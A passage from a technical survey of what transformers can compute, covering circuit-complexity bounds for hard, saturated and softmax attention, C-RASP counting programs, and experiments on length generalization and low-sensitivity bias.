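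*Majority*, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s, is outside AC0. For five bits, a circuit can compute majority with an AND gate for each of the 10 sets of three positions and an OR gate that combines their outputs. For 101 bits, the same design needs about $2\times10^{29}$ AND gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that no constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute majority with polynomial size. The class TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate with $k=51$ decides majority on 101 bits.

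### Why hard attention cannot count

A hard head copies the vector of a single position, so a few symbols can occupy all of its attention. For example, if a head selects the first 1 in the string, a 1 at the start receives all of its attention, whatever the other symbols are. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, applied this idea layer by layer to prove a result about every hard-attention transformer. For any share below 100 per cent, say 90, one can leave that share of a long string free and fix the other symbols so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the free ones, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string.

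Hard attention therefore cannot recognize majority. If all the free symbols are 1, 1s are in the majority. In a long string, changing every free symbol except the $c$ relevant ones to 0 puts 0s in the majority without changing the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong. The theorem also implies that hard attention cannot recognize correctly nested brackets or parity (whether the number of 1s is even). It holds for any feedforward layers and any numerical precision.

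The argument fails for languages in which a few symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention head can check that a string consists only of 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one, because a single 0 is enough to reject the string.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that every language a hard-attention transformer recognizes is in AC0, which is a more general limit. Their proof counts the bits needed to describe a vector. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on the symbol, its position and the length of the input. For binary strings of length 1,000, 22 bits can encode all three. In each layer, a position keeps its own vector and copies one vector for each of $H$ heads, which multiplies the number of bits by $H+1$. After a fixed number of layers, the total is still proportional to $\log n$, where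 $n$ is the input length.

A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can store it as a lookup table. Further gates compare all pairs of scores and pass on the vector with the highest score, and none of these steps requires counting.

The circuit size in this proof is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent is above $10^{13}$ for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with length and gives no useful estimate for a particular model.

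Hard attention can still do more than search for a symbol. Hao and colleagues give a two-layer model that recognizes palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and checks whether the symbols match. In abcca, the second and fourth symbols don't match. In the second layer, if there is a mismatch, the final position attends to the first one and the model rejects the string.

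### Majority with one uniform head

Saturated attention can recognize majority because a head that scores every position equally outputs the share of each symbol. In their paper on threshold circuits, Merrill and colleagues do this with one layer and one such head. For 1101001, the shares of 1s and 0s are $(4/7, 3/7)$, and the model accepts because the difference, $1/7$, is positive.

The difference can be as small as $1/n$, but layer normalization can enlarge it. The model passes the pair $(1/7, 0)$ to layer normalization, which subtracts the mean, $1/14$, and divides by the standard deviation to give $(1,-1)$. A string with more 0s than 1s would give $(-1,1)$.

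Softmax produces the same equal weights when the query and key matrices are zero, so the ability that saturated attention has and hard attention lacks doesn't require saturation.

Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on majority. They drew training string lengths from a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a maximum of 100, then tested the models on strings with mean lengths of up to 250. A model without position information generalized best, followed by one with a learned vector for each position. The model with the sinusoidal position vectors of the original transformer did worst. All three can express the same solution, since a head with zero queries and keys ignores positions when it assigns weights. The difference therefore comes from training, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that sinusoidal vectors give the wrong inductive bias for this task.

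A transformer can also combine counting with selection. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) construct a five-layer decoder that checks whether brackets of several types are correctly nested. The early layers compute the nesting depth at each position by counting opening and closing brackets. Each closing bracket then attends to the nearest opening bracket at its own depth. In the string ([)], the round closing bracket attends to the square opening bracket, and the model rejects the string because their types differ.

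### Why saturated transformers stay within TC0

The main theorem of Merrill and colleagues is that saturated transformers with floating-point numbers recognize only languages in TC0. A float here is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The feedforward layers and the functions that compute attention scores can be any *size-preserving* functions, meaning that the output has at most a constant times as many bits as the input. Ordinary feedforward layers satisfy this condition.

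The first half of the proof shows that every vector needs only $O(\log n)$ bits, that is, at most a constant times $\log n$. The averages are the hardest part because each can depend on all $n$ positions. When a head adds $n$ floats, the largest denominator is a multiple of all the others, so it can be the common denominator. The sum of the $n$ resulting numerators is at most $n$ times the largest one, so it needs about $\log_2 n$ extra bits, or about 10 for 1,000 values. Each layer increases the number of bits by at most a constant factor, and the number of layers is fixed.

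A vector of this size can hold a count or the address of another position, but not a copy of the whole string. A transformer can still represent a large tree by distributing it over many vectors, each with a pointer to its parent.

The second half builds a circuit for each part of a layer. For a head with scores $(2,2,1,0)$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_4$, the circuit works as follows:

1. Lookup tables compute the four scores.
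2. Comparisons between all pairs find the highest score, 2.
3. Further gates replace the values at the losing positions by zero, which leaves $v_1, v_2, 0, 0$.
4. Threshold gates add these values and count the winners.
5. A division circuit, also with threshold gates, computes $(v_1+v_2)/2$.

The feedforward layer is another lookup table. Since each part has constant depth and the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth. Only the last two steps need threshold gates, so averaging takes the model from AC0 to TC0.

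The theorem has two weaknesses as a limit. First, it allows a separately designed circuit for every input length, with no general rule for producing them, and such families of circuits can recognize even some uncomputable languages. Second, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows like $\log n$. NC1 contains every regular language, which is a language that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. One regular language consists of every series of shuffles that returns five objects to their original order. Barrington proved in the 1980s that recognizing this language is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most researchers expect, saturated transformers with floats cannot recognize it at every input length.

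### Rational numbers remove the limit

The restriction to floats is essential. Merrill and colleagues prove that if the numbers can be arbitrary fractions, a saturated transformer with one layer and one head can recognize every formal language. A 1 at position $i$ has the value $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime number, and a 0 has the value 0. For the string 1011, the values add up to

$$\frac12+\frac15+\frac17=\frac{59}{70}.$$

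The denominator is $2\times5\times7$, the product of the first, third and fourth primes, so the 1s are at positions 1, 3 and 4. The sum therefore encodes the whole string in a single number. A feedforward function can decode that number and apply any rule to the string, even one that no computer could carry out.

In the printed proof, the head adds the values, but a uniform head averages them. For the string 101, for example, the average is $7/30$, whose denominator is divisible by 3, the second prime, although position 2 holds a 0. The feedforward function therefore has to multiply by the length first. A second head can supply the length by attending to the last position.

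Each value is small enough to satisfy the size condition, because the thousandth prime is 7,919 and fits in 13 bits. But the primes share no factors, so the denominator of a sum can be the product of all of them, and for 1,000 positions that product takes about 11,000 bits. Floats avoid this growth because their denominators are all powers of 2. Hard attention stays within AC0 even with arbitrary fractions, because it never adds vectors from different positions.

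Merrill and colleagues consider the prime encoding unrealistic and use it to justify the restriction to floats. The encoding also shows that saturation alone does not limit a transformer to TC0.

### The same limit for softmax

The proof for saturated attention does not directly cover softmax, because the exponential function is not size-preserving. The score 1,000 fits in 10 bits, but the whole-number part of $e^{1000}$ takes 1,443 bits.

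Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the TC0 limit for softmax transformers that round every number to $O(\log n)$ bits. After rounding, a lookup table can give the exponential of each score, and threshold circuits can add the results and divide by the total. Their version is also *uniform*, meaning a simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which is roughly the number of bits real models use for each number. The TC0 limit therefore holds whether or not training saturates attention.

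### Simulating hard attention with softmax

Softmax also has a limitation that hard and saturated attention lack. Hahn proved that changing one input symbol changes a softmax transformer's output by only $O(1/n)$, provided that the parameters and position vectors stay within bounds that do not depend on $n$ and the functions between attention layers do not magnify small differences without limit. Hard attention avoids this limitation because one symbol can determine which position the head selects.

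A small change can still be enough to give the right answer. In the majority construction, for example, flipping one bit changes the difference between the shares by only $2/n$. Small changes become a problem when one part of a model passes its result to another part that needs a clear 0 or 1.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* gets around this by using a temperature that falls with length or position vectors that grow with it. Suppose that a head has to find the most recent position with some property. With a temperature of $1/n$, the construction in effect gives position $j$ the score

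$$3j+6n \ \text{ if } j \text{ has the property}, \qquad 3j \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The most recent position with the property then scores at least 3 higher than every other and gets at least about 95 per cent of the weight. A feedforward layer turns results below 1/4 into 0 and results above 3/4 into 1, so the error doesn't reach the next layer. By combining such steps, a softmax transformer can simulate every causally masked hard-attention transformer that has no position information other than the mask.

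With 4,000 tokens, however, these scores span a range of almost 36,000, about a thousand times the largest spread measured in Gemma. The highest scores are well above the level at which training diverged in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

Saturated attention is harder to simulate, because its averages can take too many values for a feedforward layer to round them to the right one. The required temperature depends on the *gap* $\gamma$, the difference between the highest score and the next distinct one. The exponential bound on the weight outside the tied winners implies that this weight stays below $\varepsilon$ if one multiplies the scores by

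$$\frac1\tau=\frac1\gamma\ln\frac n\varepsilon.$$

Many published constructions have gaps that shrink quickly as the input grows. The multipliers below are for 1,000 positions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, with the gap set to exactly the power of $n$ shown.

| Gap | Construction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | Recalling the last value written to memory | 11,500 |
| $1/n^2$ | Matching and copying several times in a row | 11.5 million |
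| $1/n^3$ | Programs in S-RASP, a language for string transformations | 11.5 billion |

These multipliers cover one layer. For a whole transformer, the paper proves that

$$\frac1\tau=O\!\left(\frac1\gamma\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}\right)$$

is enough to make the error fall as fast as any chosen power of $1/n$, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before.

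Large weights multiply the scores by the same constant at every input length. With a gap of $1/n$, a multiplier of 1,000 keeps the error below 1 per cent only up to about 100 positions. Growing weights can therefore let a softmax transformer imitate such a construction on short inputs, but the imitation will eventually fail on longer ones. Layer normalization might help, but the paper leaves it out of the analysis.

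### Exact descriptions

According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), researchers know exactly which languages transformers recognize when they use hard attention and strict causal masking, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. The class of languages depends on the position information the model receives.

| Position information | Languages recognized | Example |
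|---|---|---|
| None beyond the mask | Star-free languages | Two 1s in a row |
| Periodic | Regular languages in AC0 | Even length |
| Arbitrary | First-order logic with any property of single positions | A 1 at every prime-numbered position |

Star-free languages are those that one can define from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition.

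Lin and Barcelo (2025) report in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that no exact description is known of what saturated attention can compute with causal masking or position vectors. Saturated attention with neither does have an exact description. Such models ignore the order of the symbols and can test any condition that polynomial inequalities place on the symbol counts.

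Two uniform layers are enough, for example, to check that the number of a's is at least the square of the number of b's. The string aaaaabb followed by an end marker has 8 tokens. The first layer gives every position the share of b's, $2/8$, and the share of end markers, $1/8$. In the second layer, one head averages a value that is $2/8$ at each b and zero elsewhere, which gives $4/64$. Another head averages a value that is $1/8$ at each a and zero elsewhere, which gives $5/64$. The model accepts the string because $5/64 \ge 4/64$.

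Softmax transformers can recognize all the languages in this class, since softmax can attend uniformly too. They can also recognize every language definable in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Lin and Barcelo consider saturated transformers with only uniform heads a promising approximation of softmax transformers. This approximation keeps averaging but drops the selection of single positions, which is the part of saturated attention that is hardest for softmax to imitate on long inputs.

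*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) notes that when every number is rounded to a fixed number of bits, softmax attention becomes identical to saturated attention once the smaller weights round to zero. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, the weight of any position that scores at least 18 below the maximum rounds to zero. But in an equal average over more than about 34 million positions, every weight would round to zero, so a head with fixed precision cannot count without limit.

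In 2025, Li and Cotterell described exactly which languages one such model can recognize, a softmax transformer with fixed precision, strict causal masking and no position vectors. They are the languages definable in a logic whose only temporal operator means that something was true at some earlier position. This logic cannot refer to the immediately preceding symbol, so the model cannot recognize the language of strings that contain two 1s in a row, although a hard-attention transformer with the same masking can.

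How softmax fits among these classes is only partly known. Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer for parity, which hard attention cannot recognize. In 2025 Lin and Barcelo still listed as an open question whether softmax can recognize everything that hard attention can. The simulation described above answers this for masked models without position vectors, but only if the softmax model has a temperature or position vectors that depend on the input length.

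### Capacity and learning

These classes describe behavior as input length grows without limit. A model with a maximum input length handles finitely many strings, and a constant-depth lookup table can classify any finite set of them. For such a model, membership in AC0 or TC0 rules out no function unless one also limits circuit size.

An upper bound also doesn't determine which of the permitted functions gradient descent finds. Majority and parity are both in TC0 and outside AC0, and softmax transformers can express both, but Lin and Barcelo describe majority as efficiently trainable and parity as extremely difficult to train to high accuracy.

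## Which programs training finds: counting and length generalization

Researchers often train a model on short strings and test it on longer ones to find out which functions training favours. Many functions agree on all short strings but differ on longer ones, so the model's outputs on longer strings show which one it has learned. *Length generalization* means the model stays correct on strings longer than any in training.

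### Early tests on counter languages

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers on *counter languages*, which a machine can recognize by adding to and subtracting from a few counters. One of these languages, Dyck-1, contains the correctly matched strings of a single bracket type, such as (()()), and needs one counter. Shuffle-2 interleaves a Dyck-1 string of round brackets with one of square brackets, so it needs two. It contains ([)], because each type matches on its own, but not ])[(.

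Transformers generalized to longer strings on several of these languages, including Dyck-1, even without position vectors. The results on 17 regular languages were less predictable. LSTMs did well on all of them, but transformers failed on some that look very simple.

A network can fit the short strings without learning a counting rule. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) reports results on the same counter languages for Mamba, a network that reads a sequence step by step. On Dyck-1, one Mamba model scored 100 per cent at the training lengths, but 62.6 and 13.9 per cent on two ranges of longer strings. On Shuffle-6, which has six types of bracket, its corresponding scores were 100, 39.4 and 3.4 per cent.

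### The RASP-L conjecture

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing a transformer's computation. Its instructions select positions, combine their values and transform each position separately, much as attention and feedforward layers do. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed RASP-L, a version that restricts what a program can do with position numbers. They conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve.

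According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Zhou and colleagues' models generalized on counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying strings without repeated tokens. They failed on addition, parity and copying arbitrary strings, for which no RASP-L program is known. Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to improve training on parity and addition, and got strong length generalization on both. They also describe a case in which a rival theory, that a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, makes the wrong prediction.

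*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the solution by chance, but a large one with random weights mixes many computations together, and training can't strengthen the right one without some sign of progress. This objection is about whether training fits the short strings at all, while the conjecture is mainly about what happens on longer strings after training has fit the short ones. A more serious problem was that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

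### Programs that count

Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP in *Counting Like Transformers*. A C-RASP program is a list of instructions, each of which computes a truth value or a whole number for every position $i$ in the string. The program can gather information from other positions only by counting them.

| Instruction | Result at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | Whether position $i$ holds a given symbol |
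| Logic | "Not" or "and" applied to earlier truth values |
| Count | The number of positions up to $i$ where an earlier truth value is true |
| Arithmetic | The sum or difference of two counts, or the constant 1 |
| Choice | One of two counts, depending on a truth value |
| Comparison | Whether one count is at most another |

The following program recognizes Dyck-1:

1. $O(i)$ is the number of opening brackets up to position $i$.
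2. $C(i)$ is the number of closing brackets up to position $i$.
3. $V(i)$ is true if $C(i) > O(i)$, which means that a bracket has closed before it opened.
4. $E(i)$ is the number of positions up to $i$ where $V$ is true.
5. The program accepts if $E=0$ and $O=C$ at the last position.

On the string)( it computes these values:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
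| $V$ | no | no | yes | no |
| $E$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because $E$ ends at 1.

A transformer can run this program with uniform attention. In the first layer, one head gives each position the shares of opening and closing brackets so far. The two shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the counts. In the second layer, another head averages $V$. Yang and Chiang prove that softmax transformers without position vectors can carry out every C-RASP program. Their construction starts the string with a special token, whose share of the average can stand for a count of 1.

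*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds of position test. A *periodic* test can check whether $i$ is even, for example, and a *local* test can check the position a fixed distance back. To find the substring ab, a program counts the a's only at position $i-1$, which gives 0 or 1, and checks that position $i$ holds a b.

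Even with these tests, C-RASP can't express some very simple languages. One is the *flip-flop* language, which contains the strings of a, b and e whose last symbol other than e is b. It includes aabee but not abaee. Membership depends on whether a or b came last, and counts don't generally determine that. A causally masked hard-attention head can find that last symbol in one step by attending to the latest symbol that isn't e.

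### An idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that a particular learner generalizes on every task that has an extended C-RASP program. Position vectors complicate the proof. A transformer for longer inputs needs more of them, so models for different lengths have different parameters and can't simply converge to one model.

They therefore define a *limit transformer*, a single mathematical object that handles inputs of every length. All its parameters have a fixed number of bits, and each attention score includes an extra term $\phi(j,i)$ that depends on the positions of the key and the query. Every extended C-RASP program translates into a limit transformer whose position vectors repeat periodically and whose $\phi$ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance.

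For each context length $n$, the learner considers only transformers in which the effect of the position vectors depends on distance. Let $U_n$ be the set of these that give the correct output on every input of length up to $n/2$. The learner picks a transformer $T_n$ from this set that satisfies

$$\mathcal R(T_n)\le \frac1n+\inf_{T\in U_n}\mathcal R(T),$$

where $\mathcal R$ measures complexity. It adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision, the rank of the value matrices, the sizes of the parameters, and the term

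$$\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|p_1^\top K^\top Q\,p_j\right|^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K$ and $Q$ are a head's key and query matrices. This term discourages a head from attending to a distant position just because of its position vector. The width of the model costs nothing.

By the theorem, if a suitable limit transformer computes the target function, then there is a length $N_0$ beyond which every $T_n$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$, twice the length of the training inputs. The bound on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain. Conversely, if the learner generalizes in this way and its complexity stays bounded, then a suitable limit transformer exists.

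The framework also rules out some tasks. Suppose one person holds the first $N$ symbols of a string and another holds the next $N$. For a suitable limit transformer, the first person can send the second a message of at most $C\log N$ bits containing everything needed to finish the computation, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. But to check whether two binary halves are identical, the second person needs all $N$ bits of the first half. So no such limit transformer can do this at every length and, by the same argument, none can copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers.

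The learner is an assumption about training that nobody has derived from gradient descent. It selects the least complex transformer that fits the data, which AdamW does not search for. AdamW also trains on only a sample of inputs, whereas the learner is given every input, and there are about $2\times10^{15}$ binary strings of up to 50 symbols alone. Huang, Yang and colleagues offer one connection to real training: standard initialization tends to keep the position term bounded in wide models. The learner also penalizes large query-key matrices, whereas the argument for saturation assumes that these matrices grow.

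### Predicted and observed generalization

To test the predictions, Huang, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with AdamW on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They measured length generalization on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right. They chose the model settings partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols, twice the training maximum.

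Generalization matched the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks. For example, models could copy strings with no repeated symbols but had difficulty when symbols repeated. Huang, Yang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages from 2020 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four, which include the flip-flop language. Models without position vectors also generalized when the program needed no position tests.

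C-RASP predicted these outcomes much better than circuit classes did, since all the tasks are in TC0. Most of the tasks came from earlier studies, so researchers already knew some of the results the theory explains. The clean split between the 13 languages and the other four is still strong evidence, because the programs and proofs don't depend on how any model performed.

### Reading programs out of trained models

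A model could generalize without running anything like a C-RASP program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs inside small GPT-2-style models with up to four layers. They first rewrote the whole model as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax. This rewrite is exact if each layer normalization behaves like a fixed linear map. They then removed every part that hardly affected the output and, where possible, replaced the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". They counted the extraction as successful if the short program agreed with the model at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

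| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The first translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character has 16,201,616 lines, while that of a one-layer model for the same task has 56. Both translations reduce to the same three-line program, which averages over all tokens and outputs the one with the largest share.

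The model that copies strings without repeated tokens uses the same two kinds of head as the models that solved Gonon and colleagues' match-and-copy task. Earlier work had predicted this solution for the task.

Another program recognizes brackets nested at most four deep. It averages uniformly over the start token, the opening brackets and the closing brackets. After the start token and `(()`, these have shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the start token's share, so one bracket is still open. The model allows another opening bracket if this difference is less than four times the start token's share, a closing bracket if it is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero.

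The failures are harder to interpret. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested agreement between program and model on inputs of up to 150 symbols, three times the maximum training length. A program extracted from a model that doesn't generalize would therefore have to reproduce the model's mistakes on long inputs. Such a model might follow a simple rule up to length 50 and still fail this test. Conversely, five of the languages on which models generalized gave no short program. For brackets nested at most three deep, this was because the linear version of layer normalization didn't fit.

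If the 17 regular languages are the same as before, models generalized on at least one of the four that have no C-RASP program, which is a small mismatch with the earlier predictions. For each task, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues kept the model that generalized best among many settings, which makes success up to length 150 more likely. C-RASP's predictions are about all longer lengths, so success at 150 symbols doesn't refute them.

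### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for the idealized learner gives no bound on $N_0$. If the correct program is known to have size at most $c$, the learner needs strings long enough to distinguish any two programs within that size limit that recognize different languages. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from $c$, even for two-layer C-RASP programs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that any sufficient length must therefore grow faster than every computable function of program size.

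With a computable bound, one could check whether two programs recognize the same language by running both on every string up to the bound and seeing if they ever disagree. The result therefore also means that no general method can determine whether two C-RASP programs recognize the same language.

A bound on the required string length does exist for a smaller class of programs. These programs can only compare a constant with a sum of counts with positive coefficients, so they can test whether a string has more than 50 a's but not whether it has more a's than b's. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this class matches what transformers with a fixed number of bits can compute. They also prove that the required length grows exponentially with program size and that this rate is optimal.

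The number of training strings could be far larger still. There are more than $10^{308}$ binary strings with a maximum length of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, prove that the learner needs only strings with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". This makes the number of training strings exponential in program size instead of doubly exponential. The result covers the positive class and C-RASP programs without nested counts, which can compare the number of a's with the number of b's.

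This explains why transformers don't generalize well on parity for strings with at most 100 a's, even though C-RASP has a program for that task. (It has none for parity in general.) The obvious program checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, which takes 51 tests. Checking whether there are more than 100 a's takes only one comparison, with a number that has seven binary digits. For a limit of $k$ instead of 100, the bound on the number of training strings is polynomial in $k$ for the comparison and exponential in $k$ for parity.

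In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the comparison task but failed on parity for moderate $k$. The bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that parity needs exponentially many examples. They do show that one can conclude little from the existence of a C-RASP program without also knowing how long it is.

### Plans and chains of reasoning

Counting programs also help predict which longer plans a transformer can check. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, trained GPT-2-style models to judge whether a list of actions is valid and reaches a goal. In one domain, actions add balls of a given colour to a bag or remove them. If a plan may add a colour only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, the model can track the colour by counting. The colour is in the bag if its initial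 presence (0 or 1), plus the additions, minus the removals, equals 1.

Counting fails if the rules allow actions that have no effect. Starting from an empty bag, the sequence "add, add, remove" gives a count of 1, but the bag ends up empty because the second "add" has no effect. Only the last action on that colour matters, so this is the flip-flop problem again.

Sarrof and colleagues trained models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every action had to change something, but fell as plans got longer when redundant actions were allowed. They also tested Lights Out, a game on a 5-by-5 grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. When each light had a single action, whose effect depended on which lights were on, accuracy was at chance. Another version had a separate action for each combination of states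 of the affected lights, which raised the number of actions from 25 to 512. The models generalized perfectly on this version because they could count how often each light had gone on and off.

The number of objects in a plan can also grow with its length. C-RASP can't handle this because it assumes a fixed set of symbols. Sarrof and colleagues define C\*-RASP, which can test whether two objects match without knowing which objects they are. Models generalized to more objects in the domains where a C\*-RASP program exists.

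Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, apply the theory to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In principle, such steps let a transformer carry out any computation. But Kraus and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is finite and a C-RASP program can produce the steps, any problem the model solves this way is still in TC0, so the guarantee of length generalization doesn't extend to problems outside TC0.

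Their remedy again replaces retrieval with counting. A model that writes only a variable's new value at each change later has to find the latest entry. If it also writes the old value, it can count instead. After the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the variable has become 1 twice and stopped being 1 once, so it is now 1. Kraus and colleagues also give each memory location its own label, and the number of labels grows with the problem. They prove that, with these two additions, the idealized learner can generalize on any computation. In their experiments, the same additions improved length generalization on several hard tasks.

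The theory mainly covers models with absolute position vectors or none, whereas most current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with rotary encoding on two similarly structured tasks. In one, the model must use a number to jump back that many positions, and in the other it must use a letter to find the right earlier pair. Models could solve the letter task on substantially longer inputs than the number task. This agrees with RASP-L and C-RASP, which both restrict how a program can use positions.

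### Few layers instead of few rules

Whether training finds the simplest program depends on how one measures simplicity. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language that compiles to transformer weights and represents each feedforward layer as a list of if-then rules. The paper compares two programs for parity, after removing every rule not needed for the training strings.

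| Program | Rules | Layers for $N$ bits | Generalizes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a running answer from each bit to the next | 7 | $N-1$ | Any length, given enough layers |
| Count the 1s, then look up whether the count is even | 31 | 1 | Longer strings, if the number of 1s occurred in training |

Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. All of them behaved like the second program. They did fairly well on longer strings with no more 1s than the training strings, and failed on strings with more. This included models that reuse the same weights in every layer, which could in theory have learned the first program.

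Results were similar on SCAN, where a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves every example but can need up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers generalized poorly, and adding layers didn't help.

These results are evidence against a preference for programs with few rules, and suggest a preference for programs with few layers. They are less of a problem for the idealized learner, which penalizes layers directly but rules only through the size of the feedforward matrices. The evidence comes from only two kinds of task, and sequential programs may be hard to learn for other reasons, such as needing many correct steps before the answer improves. The parity solution that the models resembled also counts, using one head to collect the total.

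### Counting without saturation

Counting doesn't require saturation, as the majority construction showed, and randomly initialized heads often attend almost uniformly. The programs for the most frequent character and for brackets nested up to four deep both use uniform attention. Their success is evidence of a bias towards averaging, which saturated attention can also do, but it isn't evidence that growing weights produced the averages.

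Softmax can also count with unequal weights. If every a scores $\ln 2$ more than every b, each a counts as much as two b's, so the string aab gives the a's a share of 4/5. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a class of D-RASP programs with such weights and rounded results computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Their models for brackets nested up to 2 and 12 deep give opening and closing brackets different weights. A fully saturated head with these scores would attend to only one kind of bracket and could not compare the two.

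Saturation fits the copying program better, because the head has to find a single matching position. To put 99 per cent of its attention on one of 150 positions, a head needs a score spread of at least 9.6. Saturation only partly fits the sorting program, whose head gives the most weight to the smallest number above the current one but some to larger numbers. The feedforward layer then picks out the number with the most weight, so the discrete choice happens after attention.

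The failures are harder to reconcile with a general bias towards hard attention. Hard attention can solve the flip-flop language, and Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof that it can also verify plans with redundant actions, but trained transformers did not generalize on either. Dispersion could contribute, since a head that selects the latest relevant symbol at the training length may become less sharp on longer inputs. The models might therefore have used nearly hard attention on short strings, which a test of length generalization alone can't rule out.

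## The preference for functions of low sensitivity

Parity has no C-RASP program, which explains why transformers fail on strings longer than those they were trained on. But transformers often fail to learn parity even at the training length. One proposed reason is a bias against functions whose output depends on many input symbols at once.

### Average sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a function at a given input is the number of single-symbol changes to that input that alter the output. *Average sensitivity* is the mean of this number over all inputs of the same length.

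| Function | Sensitivity at 000 and 111 | Sensitivity at the other six strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 001, for example, changing either 0 makes the majority 1, while changing the 1 has no effect. The average sensitivities of the three functions differ more as strings get longer. With 101 bits, parity averages 101, majority about 8 and the first bit still 1. Majority's average grows like $\sqrt n$. A random Boolean function averages about $n/2$, because changing a bit changes the label half the time.

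Average sensitivity also measures how many bits a function combines. With bits written as 1 and −1, any Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, majority on three bits is $\frac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. The average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the number of bits in its product, which for majority is $3\cdot\frac14\cdot1+\frac14\cdot3=1.5$. A preference for low sensitivity is therefore a preference for functions that put most of their weight on products of few bits.

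### Random weights and random labels

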